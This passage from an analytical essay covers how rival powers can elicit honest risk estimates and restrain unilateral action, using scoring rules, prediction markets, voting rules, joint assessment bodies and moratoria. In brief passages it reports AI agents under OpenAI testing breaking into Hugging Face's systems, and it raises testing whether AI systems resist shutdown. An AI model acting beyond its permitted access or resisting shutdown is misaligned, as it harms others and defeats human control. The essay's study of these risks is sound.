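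When β is one half and the signals are −0.3 and 0.4, the risky option is worth −0.1 to one party and 0.25 to the other, so they should play safe. But if the party with 0.4 reports 0.8, the risky option appears to be worth 0.1 to its partner, and the rule selects it. Feng and colleagues prove that for any β strictly between 0 and 1, only rules that ignore the reports make honesty always the best choice. Even letting one party decide alone fails their test, because that party might regret its choice after learning what the other knew.

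Their test is strict because it requires honesty to be the best strategy for every possible combination of signals, and it rules out payments. Most of the other literature is about what payments can do.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

A proper scoring rule pays forecasters in a way that makes the true probability the best report. Suppose each power reports a probability G that an action will cause a disaster. Let X be 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't. The power receives a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to

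(X − G)²

A power that believes the risk is 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 if it reports 20% and 0.20 if it reports zero. In general, a power that believes p but reports G expects an extra penalty of (G − p)².

That loss is small compared with what a power may have at stake. If the group multiplies the penalty by $1 billion, reporting zero instead of 20% costs $40 million on average. But if the lie also raises the chance of approval by ten percentage points for a project the power values at $1 trillion, the power gains $100 billion on average. To remove the temptation, the group would have to multiply the penalty by $2.5 trillion. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with forecasters who have a stake in the decision. A payment could in principle cancel that stake, but the group would have to know how large the stake was, and a rival would have reason to lie about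 that too.

Another problem is that a catastrophe may leave nobody to pay or to spend the money. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking employees whether their firm will go bankrupt when they get their bonus only if it survives. The power that believes the risk is 20% now cares only about the 80% of cases without a disaster. If it reports a risk of G, its expected penalty is 0.8 × G², so its best report is zero.

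The group could instead pay pessimists in advance. Ignoring interest, a power that puts the risk above 20% should accept $20 million now in return for repaying $25 million if there is no disaster. But the money has to be useful before the disaster, and someone has to make the power repay it.

Less extreme events can also distort forecasts if forecasters are impatient. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, study events that could happen at any time, such as wars and technological breakthroughs. Forecasters usually get their reward when the event happens or, if it doesn't, at a final deadline. Those who prefer earlier rewards therefore care more about being right if the event comes early. Suppose an event has probability p of happening at all and q of happening early, and an early reward is worth 1 + r times as much as a late one. Under the squared penalty, the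 best report is

G = (p + q × r) / (1 + q × r)

With p = 50%, q = 20% and r = 0.5, a forecaster should report 54.5%.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this bias on Metaculus, a forecasting website that awards reputation points. Among events rated 25% likely, 23.2% happened when the question had a fixed answer date, but only 17.1% happened when the event could occur at any time before a deadline. The gap remained after they adjusted for topic and compared each forecaster's own predictions of the two kinds. The gap could also arise because people expect change too soon, but Hoga and Lehmann report that adding questions with the opposite incentive supported their explanation.

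### Scoring reports against one another

If the group will never learn the outcome, it can compare the reports with one another. Nolan Miller and colleagues proposed one such method, peer prediction, in 2005. Each power reports whether it privately judges the action harmful, and the group pays it according to how well its report predicts another power's report.

In the running example, a power should put the chance that another power judges the action harmful at 73.3% if it judges the action harmful itself, and at 26.7% if it judges the action beneficial. The group converts each report into the matching forecast and applies the squared penalty, using the report of another randomly chosen power in place of the actual outcome. If the others are honest, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.196 and a false one 0.413.

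Unfortunately, the powers can do better still if they all report that the action is harmless, whatever they believe. The penalty is then only 0.071. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers quickly found false answers that paid more than the truth. Workers who received a flat fee were more honest. The game was easy to exploit because it was simple and people played it many times, but powers with capable AI advisers could presumably exploit a harder one.

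Peer prediction also requires a power's own evidence to be related to the report that determines its reward. In an AI-assisted research project described in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an internal reviewer rejected a proposed scheme for honest grading because each grader's score depended on a quantity unrelated to what that grader had seen. Secret evidence raises a similar difficulty. In Lehmann's example of a scheme that simply rewards matching answers, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to write "lynx", because other people probably won't know the species. A power may also tamper with what its rivals observe before they report. According to *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025), earlier work on peer prediction had not considered this possibility.

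In Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), each participant gives an answer and forecasts how the others will answer. Participants earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. Suppose a large group makes judgements like those of the five powers about a harmful action. About 84% will judge it harmful, but participants will predict only 66% on average, so honest participants who judge it harmful earn a bonus.

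Unlike basic peer prediction, this method doesn't require the organiser to know the participants' prior beliefs, though participants must still have the same prior beliefs and can still collude. The original version needs a large group, but later ones work with two or three people.

Evidence that the truth serum itself makes people honest is thin, because most experiments told participants that honest answers would earn them more. In one experiment, a group asked how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%, a group that had to hand over the money gave 44%, and a group told that truthful answers would earn more said 47%. Rival powers would check that promise instead of trusting it. Lehmann also notes that these methods assume the reporter doesn't care what the organiser does with the information, which is rarely true of a power deciding whether to let a rival act.

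### Markets that price a decision

A decision market lets people bet on what will happen under each option. The group uses the prices to choose an option, then cancels the bets on the others. Traders report their beliefs by moving prices, and they profit if they make the price for the chosen option more accurate.

Always choosing the option with the best price can make lying profitable. Suppose the prices imply a 40% chance of a good outcome if the powers act and 75% if they wait. One trader knows that the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the trader corrects both prices, the group waits and, under the squared rule, pays the trader 0.0025 for correcting the price of waiting. The trader can instead push the price of waiting down to 69% and raise the price of acting to 70%. The group then acts, cancels the false bet on waiting and pays the trader 0.09 for correcting the price of acting. Lying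 earns 36 times as much and leads the group to the worse option, even though the trader has no other stake in the decision.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that forecasters again do best by being honest if every option keeps some chance of being chosen. The group can then pay more for forecasts about unlikely options, to make up for how rarely it tests them. But the group will sometimes take an action that traders consider bad. If the chance of this is 1% per decision, it will probably happen at least once in a hundred decisions, which is unacceptable if the action could be catastrophic.

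*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes asking for forecasts of something the group will observe whatever it decides. Countries considering a gene drive could bet on the results of a contained trial that will take place anyway. The usefulness of these forecasts would depend on how well the trial represents a full release.

Traders with an interest in the decision can also try to manipulate the price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this by placing bets that moved prices up or down by five percentage points in 817 markets on the website Manifold. Other traders partly reversed the changes, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, or with another source of probabilities to compare against, were harder to manipulate. A market on a secret weapons programme would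 have few informed traders and no such source.

### Large bets on one another's reports

In the 1980s, the economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed that when buyers have related information, a seller can design payments that remove nearly all the advantage of keeping it private. The group could use the same idea to make lying as expensive as it likes. Each power would report its judgement, and the group would attach to that report a bet on whether another power will report the same.

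Suppose a power in the running example could gain $1 trillion by lying. The group pays it $0.57 trillion if a randomly chosen power agrees with its report and charges it $1.57 trillion if not. An honest power expects agreement 73.3% of the time, so it breaks even on average. A liar expects agreement only 26.7% of the time and loses $1 trillion on average, which cancels the gain from lying.

A power that reports honestly must therefore accept a 26.7% chance of paying $1.57 trillion. If the powers' judgements were right only 55% of the time, they would be barely correlated, and the possible charge would have to rise to $50.5 trillion.

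*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2018) lists reasons such payments can fail, including risk aversion, limited budgets and collusion. It proves that the method still works when there is a little uncertainty about what the parties believe, but not when there is a lot. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) shows that in some auctions the seller can use a modest number of past samples instead of exact knowledge of the buyers' values. Nobody has a comparable sample of irreversible actions affecting the whole world. The powers also have no authority above them to make the loser of a trillion-dollar bet pay.

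### When one power's evidence matters to another

Crémer and McLean's payments need correlated evidence. In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1998) found that when each party's evidence is independent of the others' evidence but affects the others' payoffs, payments generally can't both make honesty each party's best strategy and lead the group to the option with the highest total value, even if an outsider subsidises them.

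The problem is clearest when a power's evidence matters only to someone else. Suppose power A gains 3 from a cooling project and privately knows whether power B will lose 1 or 5 from reduced rainfall. The group should go ahead if B's loss is 1 and stop if it is 5. But A's payoff from each report doesn't depend on B's actual loss, so A will always report 1 if the group pays it less than 3 for stopping the project, and always report 5 if the group pays more. A payment of exactly 3 would leave A indifferent and so willing to be honest, but the group would need to know A's exact gain, which is usually private too.

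A subtler problem arises when evidence also affects the power that holds it. Suppose A has one piece of evidence about acting and another about waiting. Good news about acting is worth 1 to A and 3 to all the powers together, while equally good news about waiting is worth 1 to A and 1 to all together. A therefore gives both pieces of evidence equal weight when it compares the options, but the group should give the news about acting three times as much weight as the news about waiting. Paying A for choosing one option makes A more likely to favour it, but doesn't change how A weighs the evidence. The group can therefore get both honest reports and the best choice only if A's weights happen to be in the same ratio as the group's.

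Payments can still secure honest reports in a wide range of cases if each power's evidence amounts to a single number, provided that good news for a power and good news for the group favour the same options. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) describes a suitable rule for public projects. The group combines the reports into a score, goes ahead if the score is high, stops if it is low and draws lots in between. Evidence about geoengineering would be hard to reduce to one number, since it concerns temperature, rainfall and many regions.

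Cohen, Feldman and colleagues (2022), in *Interdependent Public Projects*, studied how much value a group can guarantee if it does not always have to make the best choice. In the worst case, no rule that makes honesty each member's best strategy does better than choosing a project at random. If the group can exclude some members from using the project, as with a library, it can guarantee a quarter of the best possible value. This guarantee does not apply to a change in the climate, because nobody can be excluded from it.

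These results are about guarantees, so honest reports may still be useful in many particular cases. They also leave open whether correlated evidence would help, as Jehiel and Moldovanu suspected.

### When too much approval counts against acting

A group that knows its members favour action can allow for this when it counts votes. Kattwinkel and Winter (2026), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, found that when all members share the same bias and the rule's designer is more cautious than they are, the best rule is to act only if neither too few nor too many members approve.

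In their example, nine members each receive a signal that is right two thirds of the time. The members want to act if at least three signals are favourable, while the designer wants at least five. Suppose the designer requires five approvals. A member with an unfavourable signal can change the result only when exactly four others approve. If those four voted honestly, there are four favourable signals, which is enough for the member to want to act, so it has reason to approve too.

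If the committee refuses to act on unanimous approval, such a member risks blocking a good action by falsely approving it. Suppose a nine-member committee acts only if four to eight members approve. A false approval causes the action if exactly three others approve, but blocks it if all eight others do. The first case is about sixteen times as likely as the second, but the member thinks three favourable signals only just justify acting. With eight, the action is almost certainly good, so the member would badly regret blocking it.

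For example, suppose good and harmful actions are equally common. The designer thinks missing a good action is as bad as taking a harmful one, but the members think it is sixteen times as bad.

| Approvals needed out of nine | Wrongful action | Wrongful inaction |
|---|---|---|
| At least five, if members were honest | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| At least five, strategic votes | 93% | 0.4% |
| At least three, honest votes | 62.3% | 0.8% |
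| Four to eight, honest votes | 35.0% | 6.8% |

Honesty is an equilibrium in the last two rows. The upper limit reduces wrongful action from 62.3% to 35.0%, but it makes the committee reject some of the actions with the strongest support. The Sanhedrin's rule against unanimous convictions could therefore make sense even if nobody had bribed or threatened the judges.

Best, Quigley and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Confer*, reached a similar result for large groups in which each person knows a different part of the answer. Nobody in such a group can check one report against another. In their small example, two advisers each see −1, 0 or 1, and the action is worth the sum. The decision-maker wants to act only if the sum is positive, but the advisers always want action. A single adviser who saw both numbers would be useless, because it would always recommend acting. With two advisers, the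 decision-maker can always act when the reported sum is 0, act a third of the time when it is 1 or 2, and never act when it is negative. Exaggerating can then reduce the chance of action from certainty to one third. Under this rule, the decision-maker gains a third of what it would gain from knowing the true sum.

Rival powers would find such rules hard to keep. If all nine members approved the action, they would know it was probably good and would want to ignore the upper limit. If they talked beforehand, they could also arrange for one of them to object. The rule needs an outsider who knows the group's bias and can enforce the result.

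### Forecasts that nobody can soon check

Researchers have recently proposed ways to reward long-range forecasts before the outcome is known. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that may close at random after any report. It pays all but a few participants according to how closely their forecasts match the final one. The final forecaster has seen the earlier reports, so the final forecast can stand in for the true outcome. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, conclude that honest reporting is the best strategy in such a market only if participants have the same prior beliefs. Rivals who disagree about a technology's danger often have different priors.

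*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes letting people trade evidence as well as forecasts, so that others can see the reasons behind a price. It acknowledges that the guarantees of peer prediction do not directly apply when the same people both trade and check the evidence, as rival powers would. *Save 2050* (2026) suggests scoring claims about the period up to 2050 in stages, using early indicators and comparisons between forecasters, and sharing rewards with earlier predictions that influenced a successful one. This is only a proposal, and a power might be able to manipulate the indicators its score depended on.

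AI forecasters could quickly build up a long test record, which would be a reason to let an AI decide, but such a record covers only questions that already have answers. *FOReCAst* (2025), a test of AI forecasting based on Metaculus, includes only questions with a definite answer and at least 100 human forecasts. A good score on such a test is weak evidence that an AI can judge the risk of an unprecedented action whose worst outcome would leave no one alive to record it.

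Rivals would suspect an AI forecaster of favouring whoever trained it, just as they would an AI decider, and a good record on past questions would not rule out bias on the decision that matters. Each power could run its own system on shared evidence and look for unexplained differences between the forecasts, but this would not reveal evidence that a power had withheld from every system.

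## Joint scientific assessment bodies

Rivals that don't trust one another's estimates can ask a joint group of scientists to examine the evidence and publish a single assessment before anyone decides. If the five powers in the running example told such a group everything they knew and accepted its report, they would all hold the same estimate. The risk of wrongful action would then fall from 57.8% to 1.3%, even if each power remained free to act alone and none promised to obey a vote.

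Partial sharing also helps. In the next table, each power combines the group's report with whatever it has kept secret and acts if the resulting estimate is positive.

| What the powers share | Wrongful action (V = −1) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Half of each power's evidence | 9.4% |
| Everything, except that one power shares nothing | 2.6% |
| Everything | 1.3% |

When each of the five powers shares half its information, the result is worse than when only one power is secretive, partly because all five still hold secrets and the one whose secret information looks most favourable decides for the rest.

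### Where bias and vetoes enter

Someone first has to choose the experts. Governments can nominate people whose views they already like. The best-informed candidates may work for the companies whose products the body assesses. Regional balance makes a report harder to dismiss as one country's work, but it can exclude specialists if most of them live in a few places.

The experts then need data, and the owners of the data may decide what to hand over. Suppose half of all secret test results are alarming. A power withholds every alarming result, and for military reasons it also withholds half of the reassuring ones. The body then sees only reassuring results, although two-thirds of the withheld results are alarming. If the power had no innocent reason for secrecy, the others could treat every refusal as evidence of an alarming result.

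Experts can recreate the unilateralist's curse within their group when they draft a report. Suppose five experts have estimates like those of the five powers, and they issue a warning only if all five think the action is harmful. They will fail to warn about an action worth −1 in 57.8% of cases, because the most optimistic expert can block the warning. Experts who pool their evidence before drafting avoid most of this problem, since they then have much less to disagree about.

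Government approval adds more vetoes. If each of 195 governments had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, at least one would object to 86% of sentences. Authors can often get a sentence approved by making it vaguer, but readers may then be unable to tell what the evidence showed.

A finished report can fail to reach the people who need it. A government can delay it, classify part of it, or publish a more convenient summary of its own. The report may also arrive after someone has already acted.

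### Climate, ozone and nuclear tests

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, reviews published research. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected bureau selects them. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 review comments. Government delegates then had to agree on the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. They accept the much longer chapters as a whole. The authors can refuse any wording in the summary that contradicts the chapters.

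In 2014 delegates removed about three quarters of a draft summary's text on international cooperation, according to the economist Robert Stavins, a lead author of the underlying chapter. The chapter itself was unchanged, so the veto hid the findings only from readers who stopped at the summary. One benefit of line-by-line approval is that a government that has accepted every sentence of a summary will find it awkward to dispute the science in later negotiations.

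The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has assessment panels that cover the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The panels report at least every four years, and governments do not negotiate their text. The technology panel recruits many experts from industry, who know which substitutes work but have commercial reasons to favour some of them. This is a source of bias, but without those experts the panel would have known much less about how fast companies could stop using the chemicals.

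In the early 1980s, governments could choose among several national assessments of the ozone layer. A joint assessment by about 150 scientists, published in 1986, gave them a common starting point. They signed the Montreal Protocol the next year, although scientists had not yet established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.

Cold War rivals eventually managed a similar joint assessment for nuclear tests, but their first attempt went badly. In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva and agreed on a design for a network to detect nuclear explosions. A few months later, the United States presented data from new underground tests, which suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The data supported the American demand for more inspection, and Soviet negotiators resisted reopening the question. When scientists from both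 sides examined the data in late 1959, they could not agree and issued separate statements.

The Group of Scientific Experts began work in Geneva in 1976 and lasted twenty years. Scientists from both blocs and neutral countries designed a worldwide system for exchanging seismic records. They tested it in large trials that began in 1984, 1991 and 1995, and the system became the basis for the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

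The group's mandate did not let it judge whether the system would be good enough to verify a ban. This restriction probably protected the group, since a government that opposed a ban could always have called the monitoring inadequate. The group could keep improving the instruments during years when the treaty talks made no progress. Seismic records were also relatively safe to share, because they mostly show earthquakes and no country can keep the waves from a large explosion within its borders.

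### Does consensus make findings too cautious?

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and fear raising a false alarm, so their assessments tend to understate how fast or severely the climate will change.

Sea level is the best-known example. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors did not think they could estimate it well enough. The report disclosed this, but readers could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Anny Cazenave found in 2012 that the sea had been rising by about 3.2 millimetres a year since 1993, compared with an IPCC best estimate of 2 millimetres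 a year.

They also found that global warming had closely matched the IPCC's projections, so the understatement was not general. The IPCC has also exaggerated, as when its 2007 report wrongly gave 2035 as a date by which Himalayan glaciers could disappear and reviewers failed to get this corrected. It is also hard to tell how much of the caution comes from consensus drafting. A different drafting rule will make little difference if individual scientists are reluctant to raise alarms.

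When a body cautiously understates the harm of a risky action, it makes the powers less careful. If it pools all the evidence of the five powers but understates the harm by 0.5, the risk of wrongful action rises from 1.3% to 13.2%. If the danger lies in the status quo, understating it makes the powers too slow to act. A body could limit the damage by asking each expert for a private estimate before drafting begins and publishing the full range of estimates beside the agreed text.

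### Two assessment bodies for AI

AI has two such bodies. The first, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, produces the International AI Safety Report. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, commissioned the report in 2023 to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, as she recalled in The Independent's *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*. An interim version came out in 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second, with contributions from more than 100 experts, in February 2026. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in, so no government can veto the text. China supported the second edition, but the United States declined to back it.

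The UN General Assembly set up the other body in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has forty members, who serve in their personal capacities. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, members serve for three years and a fuller report will follow in 2027. The panel's mandate is to document evidence, consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy.

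The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. One of its main findings concerns an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to make important decisions about AI but may get it too late. The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Because unanimity is not required, one unusually optimistic expert cannot remove a warning.

Bias can still enter the drafting under a loose rule. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI describes systems that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who design and train them. He traces the wording to earlier international definitions and argues that the panel, while trying to be neutral, took a political position that makes developers look less responsible. He also points to a passage in the panel's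 report that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, so the definition did not shape the whole report.

The panel has shown that it can work quickly. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 21 September the panel had released a brief on the incident, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel concluded that stopping these agents was no assurance that people could reliably control more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring. To publish this fast, it released an unedited version. IPCC assessments take years, which would be far too slow for AI.

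The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, disagree about the panel. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China voted in favour and has generally supported a central role for the UN in governing AI. The American government has preferred agreements with its own companies. In September President Trump had several technology executives sign one that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

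American opposition matters a great deal because much of the evidence is in the United States. By the panel's figures, the country has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Two Americans sit on the panel, but they serve as individuals and can't commit their government or any company to open its records.

Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Line-by-line approval would give governments more of a stake in the panel's findings, but it would also let each of them weaken those findings.

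In Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, and called for common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

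Common methods may be the easiest of these to achieve. Like the seismic experts, scientists from rival powers could agree on how to test AI systems for a dangerous ability before their governments agree on what to do about the results. But such a test is useful only if someone can run it on the system in question, whereas seismologists can detect a large explosion from another continent.

### Access to what developers know

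The UN panel's role is scientific rather than regulatory (UN News, 2026), so it cannot order a company to open its records. According to its preliminary report, companies largely design the safety tests for their own models. The report adds that the law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 shows what assessors can learn with better access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team examined internal performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.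 Outsiders could hardly have worked this out from public information.

The estimate was still uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 with other companies' models included. METR writes that much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Scientists with the same data may therefore reach different conclusions, as the seismologists did in 1959.

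Although Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. The agreement also let METR disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it. METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are a useful safeguard because they tell readers which conclusions they must take on trust.

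Access also allowed METR to disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A body that relied on the company's published report would have had much less basis for that disagreement.

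Rival powers might not grant even this much access. METR does not build competing models, and its favourable conclusions can help a company win the trust of customers and regulators. A joint body of rivals, however, would include experts whose governments might use what they learned. A state would be at least as reluctant as Anthropic to help its competitors, and the evidence might also reveal its military weaknesses.

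Powers might accept a narrower exchange. For instance, they could let outsiders measure whether a system resists shutdown without showing them how it was trained. One power's refusal need not ruin the assessment, since the risk of wrongful action is only 2.6% when four of the five share everything. But that figure is based on the assumption that all five powers' evidence is equally good. If the power that refuses is the only one that has built the system being assessed, the body's report may be of very little use.

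### When sharing the evidence is dangerous

Some evidence is harmful if the wrong people get it, even if everyone who asks for it means well. Proof that a virus can become more contagious may contain instructions for how to make it more contagious. Evidence that AI research is accelerating may show other developers how to speed up their own.

Publishing the conclusions and restricting the details is a compromise that can be difficult in practice. In 2011 two research teams modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board recommended that journals leave out the key details, and officials looked for a way to give them to scientists with a legitimate need. Nobody found a workable system quickly enough. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, the board supported publication. Those involved were mostly public-health officials and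 scientists with broadly similar aims. Military rivals would find it harder to agree on who could see the details.

In the running example, the average of the five powers' honest estimates is as accurate as a joint study of all their evidence, so each power could submit one number and reveal nothing else. But the others couldn't check whether that number was honest, which brings back the problem of paying for truthful reports. They also couldn't see whether two estimates relied on the same study. If four powers used one study and the fifth used another equally good one, a simple average would wrongly give the first study four times the weight of the second.

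A small team that all the powers trusted could examine the secrets in a secure room and publish only its estimate, though its members would remember what they had seen. An AI system could do the reading instead and then be erased, but each power would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the system and that it could not leak the secrets. In either case, everyone outside the room would have to accept a conclusion they could not check.

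### What shared evidence leaves unsolved

If the five powers rely completely on a joint report and it is wrong, they will all make the same mistake, and voting afterwards will not correct it. If the body's methods added a common error with a standard deviation of only about 0.3 to the pooled evidence, the report would be no more reliable than a majority vote among five powers that had shared no evidence.

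The powers can keep some protection by recording their own estimates before they read the report. If all five had thought an action harmful and the body reports that it is safe, they should find out why before anyone acts. The report may contain evidence none of them had seen, or the body may have made a mistake. A second body that used different methods would provide another check, but each power could then cite whichever report it preferred.

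Shared evidence also cannot settle a disagreement over values. Governments have approved IPCC summaries since 1990 and still dispute who should cut emissions and by how much. A good report can at least show that a dispute is about values, so that the powers stop waiting for more research and start to bargain. But it may also encourage a free driver. If the nation that wants 10 units of cooling has held back only because it feared side effects, a report that ruled them out would remove its reason to wait.

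## International moratoria as precedents

Powers that accept the same evidence still need some assurance that none of them will act anyway. Scientists and governments have several times agreed to suspend an activity that any one of them could have carried out alone. Such a moratorium can be a binding treaty or only an appeal. The cases differ in who could act alone, how the parties agreed, how long the restraint lasted, who broke it and what resulted from the breach.

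### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried about putting genes from tumour viruses into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

Perhaps a few dozen laboratories could have done this work, and most of them depended on public money. Stanley Cohen, who signed the letter, had developed one of the small rings of DNA used to carry foreign genes into bacteria. He asked laboratories that wanted it to promise not to use it for the riskiest experiments.

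The pause lasted seven months, and nobody appears to have broken it. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed, with few dissenters, that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules for the researchers it funded. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene broke those rules by using a carrier the agency had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work, and the breach did no known harm. The agency later relaxed the rules as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than Berg's group had feared.

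The scientists gave up little by complying with this pause. It was short, they expected to resume their work, and they would have gained almost nothing from a secret experiment because their rewards came from publishing.

Heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo and so of any descendants, was much harder to restrain. By 2018 the editing tool CRISPR was cheap, and hundreds of teams with access to a fertility clinic could have tried it. No binding international agreement existed. The organisers of a 2015 summit had said only that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed.

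In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born in 2019. His application for ethical approval had cited a report by the American national academies as support, although the experiment did not meet the report's conditions. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none had made them public.

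If 500 teams could do such an experiment and each had a 0.5% chance of deciding to go ahead, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would do so. With five teams, the chance would be 2.5%.

The breach exposed three children to unknown risks, but no further births from edited embryos have become public. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime. In 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a formal worldwide moratorium. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans for a similar experiment that year, but the Russian health ministry called it premature.

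One reason may be that He Jiankui had mostly prestige to gain, and other scientists could deny him that. Money could weaken this protection. In 2025 the start-up Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million for research on embryo editing, though it said it would not start pregnancies until it had shown the method was safe.

### Antarctic minerals

A group of states governs Antarctica by consensus under a 1959 treaty. In 1988, after six years of talks, they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict rules. To take effect, it had to be ratified by every country that claims Antarctic territory, and in 1989 two of these, Australia and France, refused. Two years later the group signed the Madrid Protocol, which prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

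The need for consensus therefore first blocked mining under agreed rules and now protects the ban. The first year in which a member can demand a conference to review the ban is 2048, which is often mistaken for its expiry date. Lifting the ban then would require a majority of the parties, including three quarters of the 26 states that had decision-making rights in 1991, and binding rules on mining would have to be in force first. However, if the parties approve a change that has not taken effect within three years, any of them can withdraw on two years' notice.

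Nobody has openly broken the ban on Antarctic mining in the 35 years since it was signed, although critics suspect that Russian surveys of the seabed off Antarctica are disguised prospecting. There has been little temptation to break it, because the ice averages about two kilometres thick and nobody has found a deposit that would repay the cost of reaching it.

### Geoengineering

In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty with more than 190 parties, agreed by consensus on a text about geoengineering. It invites governments to prevent any geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and they have considered the risks. Small, controlled scientific studies are exempt. The text isn't binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

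Private actors were the first to test the moratorium on geoengineering. In 2012 an American businessman, Russ George, worked with a village on Canada's west coast to spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific, hoping to feed plankton that would absorb carbon dioxide. In 2022 the founder of the American company Make Sunsets released balloons in Mexico carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, and the company began selling "cooling credits". Mexico announced a ban on such experiments in response. Neither release was large enough to affect the climate measurably.

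University projects proved easier to stop. Dreiman and Green (2025) note in *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* that two planned outdoor projects, Harvard's SCoPEx and Britain's SPICE, were stopped before they began. So far, the actors who asked for permission have been restrained the most.

Funding has grown. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the planet, including small outdoor experiments, and the start-up Stardust raised $60 million to develop reflective particles. Stardust says it would release them only if governments asked it to. These programmes may fit the research exemption, but it is hard to say where research ends. Dreiman and Green cite the climate scientist Alan Robock and colleagues, who argue that nobody can study stratospheric cooling accurately without doing it at full scale.

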